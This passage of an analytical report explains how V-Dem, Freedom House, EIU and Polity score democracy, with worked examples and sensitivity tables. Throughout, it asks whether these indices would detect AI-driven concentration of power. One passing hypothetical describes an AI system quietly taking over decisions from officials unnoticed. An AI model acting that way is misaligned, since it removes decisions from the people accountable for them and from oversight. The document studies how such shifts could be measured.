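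V-Dem's estimates can change sharply when the expert ratings do, because the model does not tie each year's value to the one before. V-Dem tested versions that did, which would have made the estimates steadier, but rejected them. In those versions, Germany's good scores after the war raised its score for the Holocaust, which every expert had placed in the lowest category.

A break can also appear because the experts have changed. Some stop taking part, and their replacements may judge a country against its recent past rather than the whole period since 1900. V-Dem asks replacements to rate earlier years too, so that the model can compare them with their predecessors. Since 2020 it has also asked them to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, to give them a longer view of the country. Pemstein and colleagues still list turnover as a weakness, because one person's change of mind matters more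 on a panel of four than on a panel of six. When a single indicator falls, it is worth using the anonymous individual ratings that V-Dem publishes to check how many experts rated it and whether they were the same people as the year before.

### How the model compares with simple averages

Nobody knows the true level of political killings in a country, so real data cannot show whether the model's estimates are more accurate than simple averages. Marquardt and Pemstein therefore ran simulations in which they chose the true values. They kept V-Dem's pattern of who had rated which countries and years, and generated artificial ratings under 21 sets of conditions. Some sets gave all the experts the same standards and reliability, while the rest varied one or both. In the worst cases, the variation was so large that about 18% of the experts tended to give higher ratings when the true situation got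 worse.

The table shows four of these conditions. The model is an earlier version of the current one, with separate thresholds and reliability for each expert. The rank correlation measures how well each method puts the cases in the right order, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Simulated experts | Rank correlation, simple average | Rank correlation, model | Share of the model's 95% intervals containing the true value |
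|---|---|---|---|
| Same standards, equal reliability | 0.74 | 0.69 | 90% |
| Same standards, very unequal reliability | 0.63 | 0.70 | 93% |
| Very different strictness, equal reliability | 0.45 | 0.49 | 61% |
| Very different strictness, very unequal reliability | 0.41 | 0.55 | 60% |

The model does slightly worse than averaging the ratings when experts are all alike, because it corrects for differences that do not exist. Its advantage is clearest when some experts are much less reliable than others. Marquardt and Pemstein (2021) later compared several methods in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* and again found that averages did about as well as models of this kind when experts made small errors, and worse when they made large ones.

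In the last column, where some experts were much stricter than others across the whole scale, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 60% of the time. Marquardt and Pemstein consider differences that large highly unlikely in a real survey. On the real ratings of political killings, the model's estimates were also close to the simple averages, and the main gain was narrower intervals. A large fall in an indicator is therefore unlikely to come from the model alone and will normally be visible in the raw ratings too.

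### If all the experts become stricter

In all these simulations, each expert's standards stayed the same over time. The model cannot correct for a change in standards that many experts share.

The reason is in the formula for the probability of an answer. The thresholds and the true value appear in it only as the gap between them, τₖ − *z*. Suppose that nothing changes in the country but every expert raises every threshold by an amount *d*. The new gap is

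(τₖ + *d*) − *z* = τₖ − (*z* − *d*)

The right-hand side is the gap that would result if the experts had kept their old thresholds and the true value had fallen by *d*. Every answer from every expert has the same probability in both cases, so no number of ratings is enough to distinguish the two cases.

Suppose all the experts in the earlier example start with the first set of thresholds and raise them by 0.5 in the same year. Their answers then follow the stricter expert's column in the table, where 2 is the most common answer. The probabilities would be exactly the same if the experts had kept their thresholds and the true value had dropped from 0.8 to 0.3. In both cases, the country appears to fall from 2.75 to 2.29 on the experts' own scale.

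If experts lowered their ratings only because they had become stricter, V-Dem's model would estimate a real decline. It gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years, so it can't represent an expert who was lenient in 2010 and strict in 2025. If the earlier ratings have already fixed the thresholds, most of the drop in ratings has to appear as a drop in the estimate of the true value.

Recruiting more experts would not correct an error they all share. The model treats expert errors as independent, so when they all shift together, the estimate appears more certain. Marquardt and Pemstein note that experts who consistently make the same errors will agree reliably and can still be wrong. V-Dem's quality checks can also miss shared errors. They compare each expert's new ratings with their past behaviour and with colleagues' ratings of the same country, but if everyone has shifted, nobody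 stands out from the group. V-Dem does look for experts whose scores jump across the board in the latest years, but it follows up only the most extreme cases, typically less than 1% of the 1,200 to 1,700 people who take part in each update.

The same algebra means that a real decline can go unnoticed. If the true value falls by 0.5 while experts get used to the new situation and lower their thresholds by 0.5, the ratings don't change. They also don't change if the value falls and no expert perceives it, which could happen if an AI system quietly took over decisions from officials. Five experts who all saw the same ministers signing the same documents would agree, and the credible interval would be narrow.

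The problem arises only when experts' standards have recently shifted in the same direction. If experts have been equally strict in every year, they lower each year's score by the same amount, and the trend doesn't change. If only one of five equally reliable experts becomes stricter by 0.5, the estimate falls by about 0.1. If experts around the world became more pessimistic, scores would probably drop in many countries at once, so a fall in a single country needs a more local explanation. That explanation could still be a change in the experts' mood, since experts on the same country follow the same news and often know one another's work.

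Separating the two possibilities requires information beyond the ordinary ratings. Vignettes could provide some of it, because the imaginary countries they describe never change. If the same experts rated the same vignette in 2016 and 2026 and scored it lower the second time, their standards must have shifted. The measurement model uses vignettes to compare experts with one another, not with their own earlier ratings, so its published estimates do not correct for such a shift. Finding out whether experts have in fact become stricter requires separate tests. Observable indicators, which depend much less on anyone's standards, offer another check.

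## How V-Dem builds its indices and what counts as a decline

The measurement model produces an estimate for each expert-coded indicator. V-Dem combines these estimates into component indices, such as freedom of expression, and then combines the components into the EDI and the LDI. Each step usually shrinks the effect of a fall in a single indicator. Whether the resulting fall in the index counts as a decline depends on which of several rules a V-Dem publication uses.

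### From indicators to components

Factor analysis uses measures that rise and fall together to estimate a quality that nobody can measure directly. For example, legislatures that investigate the executive also tend to question ministers and have an effective opposition. V-Dem therefore treats these indicators as signs of a single quality, legislative constraints on the executive.

V-Dem uses Bayesian factor analysis, which gives a range of plausible values for each component. According to Coppedge and colleagues, it takes 600 sets of plausible indicator values from the measurement model, runs a factor analysis on each set, pools the results and converts them to a scale from 0 to 1. If experts disagree about an indicator, the credible interval widens for the component as well as for the indicator.

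Some indicators count for more than others. In its list of the indicators in each component, V-Dem (2026) gives each one a uniqueness score, *u*, which is the share of its variation that it does not have in common with the rest of the group. In a standard model with one factor, an indicator's weight is proportional to √(1 − *u*)/*u*. For the four indicators of legislative constraints, this gives approximately the following weights:

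| Indicator | Uniqueness | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature investigates the executive in practice | 0.27 | 38% |
| Other state bodies oversee the executive | 0.37 | 26% |
| Opposition parties can exercise oversight | 0.44 | 21% |
| Legislature questions officials in practice | 0.52 | 16% |

These weights are based on how the indicators have moved together in the past. If AI shifted power in a new way that affected only one indicator, the component would fall much less than that indicator, because the other three would still point to a strong legislature.

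Two of the EDI's five components, suffrage and elected officials, do not use factor analysis or expert opinions about quality. Suffrage is the share of adults with the legal right to vote. The elected officials component follows the chain of appointment from voters to the executive and counts even sham elections as elections. V-Dem's codebook warns against reading the elected officials component as an important element of democracy in its own right. Both components would stay at 1 if AI shifted power in a full democracy without changing who may vote or which offices are elected.

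The other three EDI components are clean elections (eight indicators), freedom of association (six) and freedom of expression (eight). The LDI adds the liberal component, a plain average of three indices: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive. Coppedge and colleagues say that where V-Dem has data on both law and practice, its indices rely mainly on practice.

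### The formula for the EDI

The EDI is half a product and half a weighted sum. With *O* for elected officials, *S* for suffrage, *C* for clean elections, *A* for association and *X* for expression, the formula is:

EDI = ½(*O* × *S* × *C* × *A* × *X*) + ½(*O*/8 + *S*/8 + *C*/4 + *A*/4 + *X*/4)

Coppedge and colleagues give this formula for version 16 of the data, and it matches the codebook for version 15.

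V-Dem multiplies the components because they depend on one another. Letting every adult vote matters little if the opposition cannot stand for election.

V-Dem adds the component scores because one freedom can partly make up for the lack of another. Coppedge and colleagues compare Switzerland before 1971, where women could not vote in national elections, with Italy under Mussolini. Swiss women could still join associations, go on strike and read independent newspapers. Multiplying the scores alone would give both countries zero if nobody could vote, whatever other freedoms people had. V-Dem's researchers saw no strong reason to prefer adding or multiplying, so they gave each half the weight.

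In the sum, elected officials and suffrage each have half the weight of the other components because a country can score well on them through formal rules alone. A country with elected offices and universal suffrage but zeros on everything else would have an EDI of only 0.125.

The choice of formula has little effect on how countries compare. Coppedge and colleagues tried a pure sum, a pure product and several other weightings, and the results correlated with the official index at 0.94 to 0.99. Formulas closer to a pure product gave lower scores on average, so an EDI of 0.8 does not mean that a country is 80% democratic in any sense independent of the formula.

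### The formula for the LDI

The LDI combines the EDI with the liberal component, *L*:

LDI = ¼EDI^1.585 + ¼*L* + ½(EDI^1.585 × *L*)

Half the weight is again on a product, so a country needs both good elections and strong checks on the executive to score highly.

The exponent comes from a choice about one particular case. V-Dem's researchers decided that a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component should have an LDI of 0.5. An EDI of about 0.5 is roughly where a country starts to count as an electoral democracy. If *p* is the exponent, the condition is:

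¼ × 0.5^*p* + ¼ + ½ × 0.5^*p* = 0.5

This gives 0.5^*p* = 1/3, so *p* is about 1.585.

The LDI is more sensitive to weaker courts and legislatures in countries with better elections. A fall of 0.10 in the liberal component, *L*, lowers the LDI by about 0.04 at an EDI of 0.5 and by about 0.06 at an EDI of 0.83.

V-Dem applies these formulas to 900 sets of plausible values for the components. It publishes the median result and, as with the indicators, a 68% credible interval.

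### A worked example

Suppose a democracy scores 0.90 on expression, association, clean elections and the liberal component, and 1 on suffrage and elected officials. In the EDI formula, the product of the five electoral components is 0.90³, or 0.729, and their weighted sum is 0.925. The EDI is the average of the two, 0.827.

Raising 0.827 to the power of 1.585 gives 0.740. The LDI is then 0.185 + 0.225 + 0.333, or 0.743.

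Now suppose the executive gains power at the expense of the courts and the legislature, and the liberal component falls to 0.60. The LDI becomes 0.185 + 0.150 + 0.222, or 0.557. The EDI stays the same because the liberal component is not part of it.

| Situation | EDI | LDI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Legislative constraints alone fall from 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| The whole liberal component falls from 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
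| Freedom of expression alone falls from 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The second row assumes that all three parts of the liberal component start at 0.90. A fall of 0.30 in one of them lowers their average by 0.10 and the LDI by 0.06. A fall of the same size in freedom of expression lowers the LDI by 0.15. The LDI is therefore much less sensitive to a fall in legislative constraints on the executive than to an equal fall in freedom of expression. If AI let a president bypass the legislature while journalists could still write about it, the legislative constraints index would be a better measure to check than the LDI.

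### Comparing two years

The simplest way to identify a decline is to compare a country's scores in two years. Nord and colleagues count a component as declining if it fell by at least 0.05 between 2015 and 2025 and the credible intervals for the two years do not overlap. For most single indicators, which run from 0 to 4, the fall must be at least 0.5.

By this rule, freedom of expression declined in 44 countries and improved in 11. Legislative constraints declined in 21 and improved in four. But the most heavily weighted indicator in legislative constraints, whether the legislature investigates the executive, declined in 31. The two thresholds are not equivalent, but the gap suggests that a reader who checks only the components can miss declines in important indicators.

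The requirement that the intervals not overlap is weaker than it may sound. If the two estimates have independent errors of the same size, their 68% intervals stop overlapping once the estimates are two standard deviations apart, and chance alone would produce a fall that large in about 8% of countries where nothing had changed. The minimum fall of 0.05 removes some of these false alarms.

A stricter test uses the uncertainty of the change itself. Using 95% intervals for the change in the EDI from 2012 to 2022, Knutsen and colleagues found clear falls in 32 countries and clear rises in 11. They also compared changes over one, five and ten years. The global trend was hard to see in the one-year changes, but far more countries showed a significant decline over ten years.

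A longer comparison thus makes slow declines easier to detect but their causes harder to identify. A decline between 2015 and 2025 could have ended before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so looking for an effect of AI requires knowing in which years the decline took place.

### Episodes of Regime Transformation

V-Dem's lists of autocratizing countries use a different method, Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT), which looks for the start and end of each period of change instead of comparing two fixed years. *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2024) used this method to identify 680 episodes of democratization or autocratization between 1900 and 2019.

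The method uses the EDI alone. V-Dem's *get_eps*, the documentation for the software function that finds the episodes, gives these default rules for autocratization:

- A possible episode starts when the EDI falls by at least 0.01 in a year.
- It counts as an episode once the total fall reaches 0.1.
- It ends if the EDI rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.1 gradually, or if five years pass without another yearly fall of at least 0.01.

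The five-year limit matches a typical electoral cycle. The total of 0.1 is there to keep small fluctuations and measurement errors off the list.

In the worked example, the fall in the liberal component would lower the LDI by 0.19, almost twice the total drop that the method requires, but it would not start an episode because the method uses the EDI instead. The fall in freedom of expression would start one immediately because it lowers the EDI by 0.16. Readers can easily miss this distinction in *Democracy Report 2026*, which uses the EDI to decide which countries are autocratizing but shows their LDI scores.

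A leader who weakens the courts often also restricts the press, which lowers the EDI. A concentration of power driven by AI might not follow that pattern, because a president who can run the ministries through AI may have less need to silence journalists.

A slow decline takes years to count as an episode of autocratization. If a country's EDI falls by 0.03 a year from 2026, the total decline would pass 0.1 in 2029, and V-Dem would publish that year's data in 2030. The method would then date the episode's start to 2026. Nord and colleagues count 44 autocratizing countries in 2025 and warn that this number may rise, as the 2021 count did. A country whose EDI falls by 0.009 a year would never start an episode, even though it would lose 0.18 over twenty years.

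A country can drop off the list without its democracy recovering. Nord and colleagues note that the episodes in Russia and Türkiye ended because both had become stable autocracies. Lists from before 2024 are not comparable with later ones, because V-Dem used a simpler ten-year comparison for the earlier lists.

Users can change the thresholds with V-Dem's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)* software, or apply the same arithmetic to the LDI or the liberal component. Someone looking for AI-driven shifts has good reason to do either. However, the results would not be comparable with V-Dem's own lists, and lower thresholds would produce more false alarms.

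### The four regime types

V-Dem's publications also sort countries into four types of regime, a classification called Regimes of the World. The number of countries is for 2025:

| Regime type | Main features | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedoms of expression and association | 56 |
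| Liberal democracy | The same, plus constraints on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 |

The classification uses the EDI, the liberal component and several single indicators. Weaker courts and legislatures alone can therefore change a country's type, though they can't produce an episode. The country in the worked example could stop being a liberal democracy without any change in its EDI.

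However, a change of type is a crude signal of decline. A country just above a boundary can cross it after a tiny fall, while one far above can decline for years without changing type. Nord and colleagues therefore place countries in a "grey zone" when their credible intervals cross a boundary. They count 87 democracies in 2025, but given the grey zone, the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

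A rise in the number of electoral democracies can also be misleading, because countries that stop being liberal democracies usually become electoral democracies. From 2009 to 2025, the number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56, while the number of liberal democracies fell from 45 to 31.

### Election scores between elections

Experts rate most of the clean elections indicators only when a country holds a national election. V-Dem then repeats the component's score until the next election. It does the same with the multiparty elections indicator, which is part of the freedom of association component. If a country stops holding elections altogether, V-Dem sets the clean elections component to zero.

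Suppose a country votes in 2026 and again in 2030. If the government takes control of the voter register in 2027 with an AI system that only its own staff can inspect, the clean elections component cannot show any damage until 2030. A steady score in 2028 is therefore not evidence that an election that year would have been fair. The United States had no national election in 2025, so its clean elections score for that year mostly reflects the vote in November 2024. Freedom of expression and most of the association indicators can still change every year.

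An election late in the year can also shift much of a fall in an index into the following year. V-Dem calculates each yearly value by averaging the index over the days of the year. If an election on 1 October lowers the clean elections component from 0.90 to 0.60, the average for that year is about 0.82. The next year's value is 0.60, so most of the fall appears in a year when no election took place. V-Dem also publishes its data by date, which avoids this problem.

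### Scores that change with each release

Every March, V-Dem recalculates its estimates for all years. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) gives four reasons why past scores change: experts add new ratings, they can correct old ones, some experts leave and others join, and V-Dem adds countries and years. Because the measurement model estimates everything together, new ratings for one country can slightly change the scores of another.

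V-Dem therefore advises against comparing index values from different releases. A country might have an LDI of 0.74 for 2024 in one release and 0.71 for 2025 in the next. If the newer release also gives 0.71 for 2024, there was no decline. Both values should come from the same release, and anyone who publishes a result should name it.

Recalculation could help reveal a shift of power that the first release did not show. If a court case in 2029 showed that ministers had lost control of an AI system in 2026, experts could go back and lower their ratings for 2026. The shift might then appear in a later release, though probably too late to serve as a warning.

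Expert turnover matters most where there are few ratings, and the codebook strongly advises against using estimates based on three or fewer.

### Country averages and population-weighted averages

Nord and colleagues report that the world's average LDI score in 2025 was back to its 1995 level when every country counts equally, so that the Seychelles count as much as India. When countries are weighted by population, the average was back to its 1978 level.

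| Average | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | 2025 level last seen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| By country | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Weighted by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Weighted by size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

The two kinds of average can move in opposite directions. Imagine one country with a billion people and nine with ten million each. The large country's LDI falls from 0.60 to 0.30, while each small country's LDI rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The country average rises from 0.42 to 0.48, but the population-weighted average falls from 0.58 to 0.32.

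Nord and colleagues prefer the population-weighted average because they do not think gains in small countries make up for losses in large ones. It measures how much democracy the average person has, while the country average is more useful for measuring how common decline is among governments. A weighted average can also fall without any country becoming less democratic, if populations or economies grow faster in autocracies.

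Neither average is a good way to look for AI-driven concentration of power, which might begin in only a few countries. If the LDI fell by 0.20 in five of the 179 countries that Nord and colleagues classify, the country average would drop by less than 0.006. Weighting countries by the size of their economies would make a fall in the United States or China much more visible, but it would do so whether or not AI caused the fall.

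## How Freedom House, EIU and Polity score countries

V-Dem publishes its formulas, its experts' individual ratings and a credible interval for each estimate, so an outsider can trace a fall in a score to the answers behind it. Freedom House, EIU and the Center for Systemic Peace reveal less about how they reached a score, and none of them gives a margin of error. But their arithmetic is much simpler, so a reader can usually work out by hand how many points a country would lose from a particular change. This is useful because a shift of power that does not affect elections may change the answers to only a few questions.

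### Freedom House

Freedom House measures freedom, which it believes liberal democracies secure best. It takes its standards largely from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and assesses the rights people have in practice. Both governments and non-state actors, such as armed groups, can lower a country's score.

The 25 questions fall into seven groups, and each question is worth up to 4 points:

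| Group | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Political rights: electoral process | 3 | 12 |
| Political rights: pluralism and participation | 4 | 16 |
| Political rights: functioning of government | 3 | 12 |
| Civil liberties: expression and belief | 4 | 16 |
| Civil liberties: association and organisation | 3 | 12 |
| Civil liberties: rule of law | 4 | 16 |
| Civil liberties: personal autonomy | 4 | 16 |

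Each question comes with a list of narrower ones to guide the analyst. For judicial independence, these cover how judges get and lose their jobs and whether the government obeys court rulings. Analysts do not score the narrower questions separately and can skip any that do not fit the country. On one further question, about governments that deliberately change the ethnic make-up of a territory, analysts can only subtract points, up to four.

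Freedom House's analysts start from the previous year's score and typically change it only if an event that year justifies it, such as a crackdown on the media or a country's first free election. They occasionally record a gradual change without such an event. This makes the scores steady. In figures that Pew Research Center collected, Freedom House's total for the United States was 83 in every year from 2020 to 2023, while V-Dem's LDI rose from 0.73 to 0.79.

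Starting from last year's score should prevent some false alarms. It is also a serious weakness when looking for a slow transfer of decisions to AI systems, because that transfer might never produce an event an analyst could point to.

Freedom House holds a review meeting for each region, where analysts, advisers and staff reach a consensus on scores, with staff having the final say. It names its analysts and their affiliations but publishes only the agreed score, so nobody outside the meeting can tell whether a 3 was unanimous or a compromise between a 2 and a 4. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret but releases their individual ratings.

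Freedom House's total out of 100 gives civil liberties more weight than political rights because there are more questions about them. The labels Free, Partly Free and Not Free weight the two equally. To assign a label, Freedom House converts each subtotal into a rating from 1 (best) to 7 and averages the two ratings. A country is Free if the average is 2.5 or lower and Not Free if it is 5.5 or higher. A Partly Free country can therefore have a higher total than a Free one. A country with 30 points for political rights and 35 for civil liberties gets ratings of 2 and 3, so it is Free with a total of 65. A country with 23 points for political rights and 52 for civil liberties gets ratings of 4 and 2, so it is Partly Free with a total of 75.

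Freedom House also keeps a list of electoral democracies. To be listed, a country needs at least 7 of the 12 points for electoral process, 20 of the 40 for political rights and 30 of the 60 for civil liberties. A strong democracy could lose every point on the question of who determines government policy and still score well above all three minimums.

Munck and Verkuilen's complaint about redundant indicators still applies to Freedom House's current questions. Suppose a government rigs its presidential and legislative elections, and the score for each falls from 4 to 1. Freedom House normally caps the score for whether elected leaders determine policy at the average of those two scores, so it would also fall to 1 and the country would lose nine points in total. The country would probably lose more, because separate questions cover the fairness of the electoral authorities and the opposition's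 chances of winning.

If a fairly elected president let a few unelected people run the ministries through an AI system, the country would most clearly lose points on the single question about who determines policy. The total score is most sensitive to damage to elections, because that damage affects several overlapping questions, but an AI-driven shift of power might not damage elections.

The weights are also hard to defend. Freedom House counts personal social freedoms, such as the choice of a spouse or of what to wear, as much as whether elected leaders determine policy. It explains where its standards come from but not why each question should have the same value. Its main defence is consistency, which is a good reason to compare a country's scores over time but doesn't explain the weights. It introduces changes to the method gradually so that scores remain comparable from year to year,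 and it says its reviews aim for balanced judgments even though some subjectivity is unavoidable.

### EIU

EIU's 60 questions cover elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Each answer scores 0 or 1, and some questions also allow 0.5. EIU converts the points in each category to a score out of 10, makes deductions if a country fails on a few essentials such as free and fair elections, and averages the five category scores. In the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025), the United Kingdom scored 9.58 for elections, 7.50 for the functioning of government, 8.33 for participation, 6.88 for political culture and 9.41 for civil liberties, an average of 8.34.

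The categories have equal weight but different numbers of questions, so some answers affect the total more than others. The last column shows how far the total falls, before any deductions, if one answer goes from best to worst.

| Category | Questions | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral process and pluralism | 12 | 0.17 |
| Functioning of government | 14 | 0.14 |
| Political participation | 9 | 0.22 |
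| Political culture | 8 | 0.25 |
| Civil liberties | 17 | 0.12 |

A question about political culture therefore counts more than twice as much as one about civil liberties, such as whether the courts are independent.

Because each question has so few possible answers, a change in a category's score may reflect a change in only one or two answers. In its latest edition, EIU lowered the US score for the functioning of government from 6.43 to 5.71. That is a net loss of one point out of 14, which could be one answer going from best to worst or two answers each dropping half a point.

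EIU classes a country as a full democracy if it scores above 8, a flawed democracy above 6, a hybrid regime above 4 and authoritarian at 4 or below. As with V-Dem's regime types, a small change can move a country across a boundary. Romania went from 5.99 to 6.11 in 2025 and became a flawed democracy. EIU attributed the rise to strong turnout in the last two national elections, and noted that its earlier assessments had questioned how fair and transparent the electoral process was.

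EIU has a network of 400 analysts. The latest edition of its report introduces three senior members of staff but does not say who answered the questions for each country. Our World in Data, a statistics website, notes that EIU sells the full data. A reader of the free report cannot check whether a country's score fell in the same year that a new analyst took over.

EIU defends its raters by pointing to its main business of selling country analysis to banks, companies and governments. The index draws on that analysis, and clients would presumably notice if it were often wrong. This is some evidence that EIU knows the countries it covers, but weaker evidence that its democracy scores are accurate, because clients can compare a tax policy forecast with what happens but have no similar way to test a score for checks and balances.

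The other main criticism, from Møller and Skaaning, is that EIU counts public attitudes. These attitudes affected several scores in the latest edition. Denmark rose from seventh to third in 2025 because Danes had more confidence in how their government functioned. EIU attributes this increased confidence partly to the government's handling of a dispute with the United States over Greenland, which rallied public support. In Sweden, greater confidence in political parties partly offset a downgrade on religious freedom.

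Public attitudes also affect the EIU's score for the functioning of government, the category that matters most for finding out who governs. Canada's score in this category rose partly because Canadians felt more in control of their lives and had more confidence in the government. The contented voters in Hadshar's scenario might well report more confidence in government, so a country's EIU score could rise as power became more concentrated.

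According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia, EIU fills gaps in its survey data with expert assessments and survey results from similar countries. For countries without surveys, a change in scores on the attitude questions may therefore be weak evidence of what people there think.

### Polity

Polity covers the institutions of central government and treats democratic and autocratic features as things a government can have at the same time. *Polity IV Project* (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers, 2013), the manual for the previous version, explains the scoring. Coders follow written rules to choose a category for each of six components. Those categories give a country a democracy score and an autocracy score, each from 0 to 10. The Polity score is the democracy score minus the autocracy score.

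| Component | Most democratic category | Most autocratic category |
|---|---|---|
| Competition in choosing the chief executive | +2 | −2 |
| Openness of the post to people outside a ruling family | +1 | −1 |
| Limits on the chief executive | +4 | −3 |
| Competition between political groups | +3 | −2 |
| Restrictions on who can take part in politics | 0 | −2 |

The sixth component, whether a country has settled procedures for transferring executive power, adds no points of its own. The Center for Systemic Peace suggests classifying countries that score +6 or above as democracies, those that score −6 or below as autocracies, and those in between as anocracies, or regimes with mixed or incoherent authority. Special codes mark foreign occupation, the collapse of central authority and periods of transition.

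Polity sorts countries into seven categories by how limited the executive's power is, and its manual lists examples of evidence for the main ones. A country belongs in the lowest category if the executive ignores constitutional restrictions or repeatedly rules by decree, and in the highest if a legislature or similar body is at least as powerful as the executive in most areas.

This component can register a shift in de facto power. France's score rose in the 1980s when President François Mitterrand had to govern alongside a parliament controlled by his opponents. The constitution had not changed, but the president could no longer get his way as easily.

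However, some of the evidence for the highest category is formal. For example, the executive may need the legislature's continued support to stay in office, as in most parliamentary systems. A prime minister who controlled the civil service through AI would still need that support, so a coder might see no reason to choose a lower category.

Coders still disagree despite the written rules. In 2000, the project trained new coders and had them score countries for 1999. Marshall and his co-authors compared the results with the previous year's scores for 148 countries that had not changed regime. The scores were identical in 74 countries and differed by one point in another 45. In 17, they differed by more than two points, although the researchers found no evidence of a substantive change in any. Coders disagreed most often about limits on the executive, the component most relevant to a concentration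 of power. They usually differed by one category and sometimes by two.

Instead of turning such disagreements into an interval, Polity flags each country and year to show whether the coders were confident, had made a tentative choice or had little evidence. A score can remain tentative for up to five years after a major change. For older periods, the project smoothed out minor fluctuations because historical sources were too limited to support them.

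Critics fault Polity for leaving out much of what people mean by democracy. Its manual lists civil liberties as one of democracy's three essential elements but states that the project does not code them. The score also does not depend on how many people may vote, so Switzerland had the top score of +10 for decades while women could not vote in national elections.

The Center for Systemic Peace answers that Polity describes how central government works and how groups already active in national politics compete within it. It does not cover people whom the system has not yet drawn into politics. Marshall and colleagues also advise users to examine the separate components and treat the combined score with caution, since they added it mainly because so many researchers used one. This answer is reasonable for a study of executive power, but it does not help with studying surveillance or restrictions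 on speech, through which a government might use AI to silence critics.

Polity also has trouble distinguishing between established democracies. Marshall and colleagues acknowledged that its standards for democracy were less strict than those for autocracy, which crowded many countries together at +10. If two countries with different limits on executive power both have this top score, the score does not show that one has weaker limits. They planned to spread these countries out in the next version, Polity5, but only about half of the 167 countries have refined scores so far. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page*, the values for 1800 to 1945 are still those of Polity IV.

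Polity's regular series stopped because it lost funding, and automation contributed to that loss. The Center for Systemic Peace says its US government support ended after a consultant to the government's task force on political instability developed an algorithm for scoring countries. The task force would have used any new Polity scores to check the algorithm's output. The Center has held back or delayed further updates until it finds other funding.

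The Center's scores for the United States have swung widely since then. The country ended 2020 at +5 and returned to +8 in 2021. The Center then treated the Supreme Court's July 2024 ruling on presidential immunity as the start of a transition, and from 20 January 2025 it scored the United States at 0. Under the manual's point system, seven of the eight points lost came from moving limits on the executive from the highest category to the lowest, and the eighth came from political competition. The Center has not published updates for other countries, so nobody can check whether it would have judged a similar ruling elsewhere as harshly.

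### How much limits on the executive can move each score

Suppose the legislature and the courts lose all ability to restrain the executive, while elections and freedom of speech stay the same. The table shows how far each score could fall if every relevant answer went from best to worst. The V-Dem calculation starts with the country in the earlier worked example and lowers its legislative and judicial constraints from 0.90 to 0.

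| Index | What the raters consider | Largest fall | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI | Legislative constraints; judicial constraints | 0.37 | 37% |
| Freedom House | Whether elected leaders determine policy; independence of the judiciary | 8 points | 8% |
| EIU | Supremacy of the legislature; checks and balances; independence of the judiciary | 0.40 | 4% |
| Polity | Power of legislatures, courts, parties and other groups to limit the executive | 7 points | 35% |

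The same loss could lower a country's score by more than a third of the scale in the LDI and Polity but by only a twenty-fifth in EIU's index, even if all the raters agreed about what had happened. A small fall in EIU's total is therefore poor evidence that an executive has gained little power.

The actual fall in Freedom House's total would probably be less than eight points. Executive dominance over the legislature is only one of eight matters that its guidance lists under the question about who determines policy; another is interference by the armed forces. Its questions on corruption and open government might reflect part of the damage, since they touch on independent auditors and the legislature's review of the budget. Some of EIU's other questions might too. But all these questions also cover much else, so it is hard to say how far their scores would move.

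Polity would give the clearest signal if its coders recognised what had happened. Moving from the fourth to the third of its seven categories lowers a country's score by two points, because the country loses a democracy point and gains an autocracy point. Every other step down lowers it by one. A disagreement between two coders over the fourth and third categories could therefore look like a two-point decline.

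Polity also counts limits that unelected groups place on the executive. Its manual lists the military as one such group and puts a civilian government whose policies in practice reflect the army's demands in the third category, above a government with unlimited authority. By the same logic, a coder might count a company as a limit on the executive if the government depended on the company's AI and had to give in to its demands. The country's score could then stay the same, or even improve, as elected leaders lost power to the company.

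### Agreement between indices and political slant

Democracy indices usually rank countries similarly. In *Classifying Political Regimes in Latin America* (2001), Scott Mainwaring, Daniel Brinks and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán compared their own measure with Freedom House, Polity and Przeworski's dataset. The correlations were all around 0.8 or slightly higher. Much of this agreement comes from the large differences between stable democracies and dictatorships, which almost any measure would detect.

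Møller and Skaaning's warning against swapping one index for another applies even when the two correlate closely. In *Correlation versus Interchangeability* (2003), Gretchen Casper and Claudiu Tufiş ran the same statistical analyses with different, highly correlated measures of democracy and got different results depending on the measure.

Indices that agree on how democratic a country is do not reliably agree on how it changes from year to year. In Pew Research Center's figures for the United States from 2005 to 2025, Freedom House's total and V-Dem's LDI moved in the same direction in five of the 20 year-to-year changes. They moved in opposite directions in two, including 2024, when Freedom House's total rose by a point and the LDI fell by 0.04. Only one of the scores moved in nine, and neither moved in the other four. Over the whole period, however, both fell substantially.

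Freedom House starts from last year's score while V-Dem recalculates everything, so the two can be expected to register changes at different times. A decline that appears in only one index for a year or two is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Agreement between indices doesn't prove that they are right, even if they share no data, because their raters may read the same news stories and human rights reports and could all miss what those sources missed.

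Accusations of political slant have mostly concerned Freedom House. Wikipedia's *Freedom in the World* reports that critics have pointed to the organization's funding and ideological leanings, and that Freedom House defends its ratings as independent and based on evidence. Freedom House says it used no government money for the 2026 edition of its report.

The strongest evidence of slant comes from the early years, when the political scientist Raymond Gastil ran Freedom House's ratings. Kenneth Bollen and Pamela Paxton analysed ratings from 1972 to 1988 in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy* (2000) and found that Gastil's tended to favour Christian countries and mark down Marxist–Leninist ones. In a 2016 article, Nils Steiner compared Freedom House with other indices to test for favouritism towards US allies. He found strong evidence of it before 1988 and weaker signs afterwards. Freedom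 House replaced Gastil's system with a larger team of analysts in 1989, which may explain some of the improvement.

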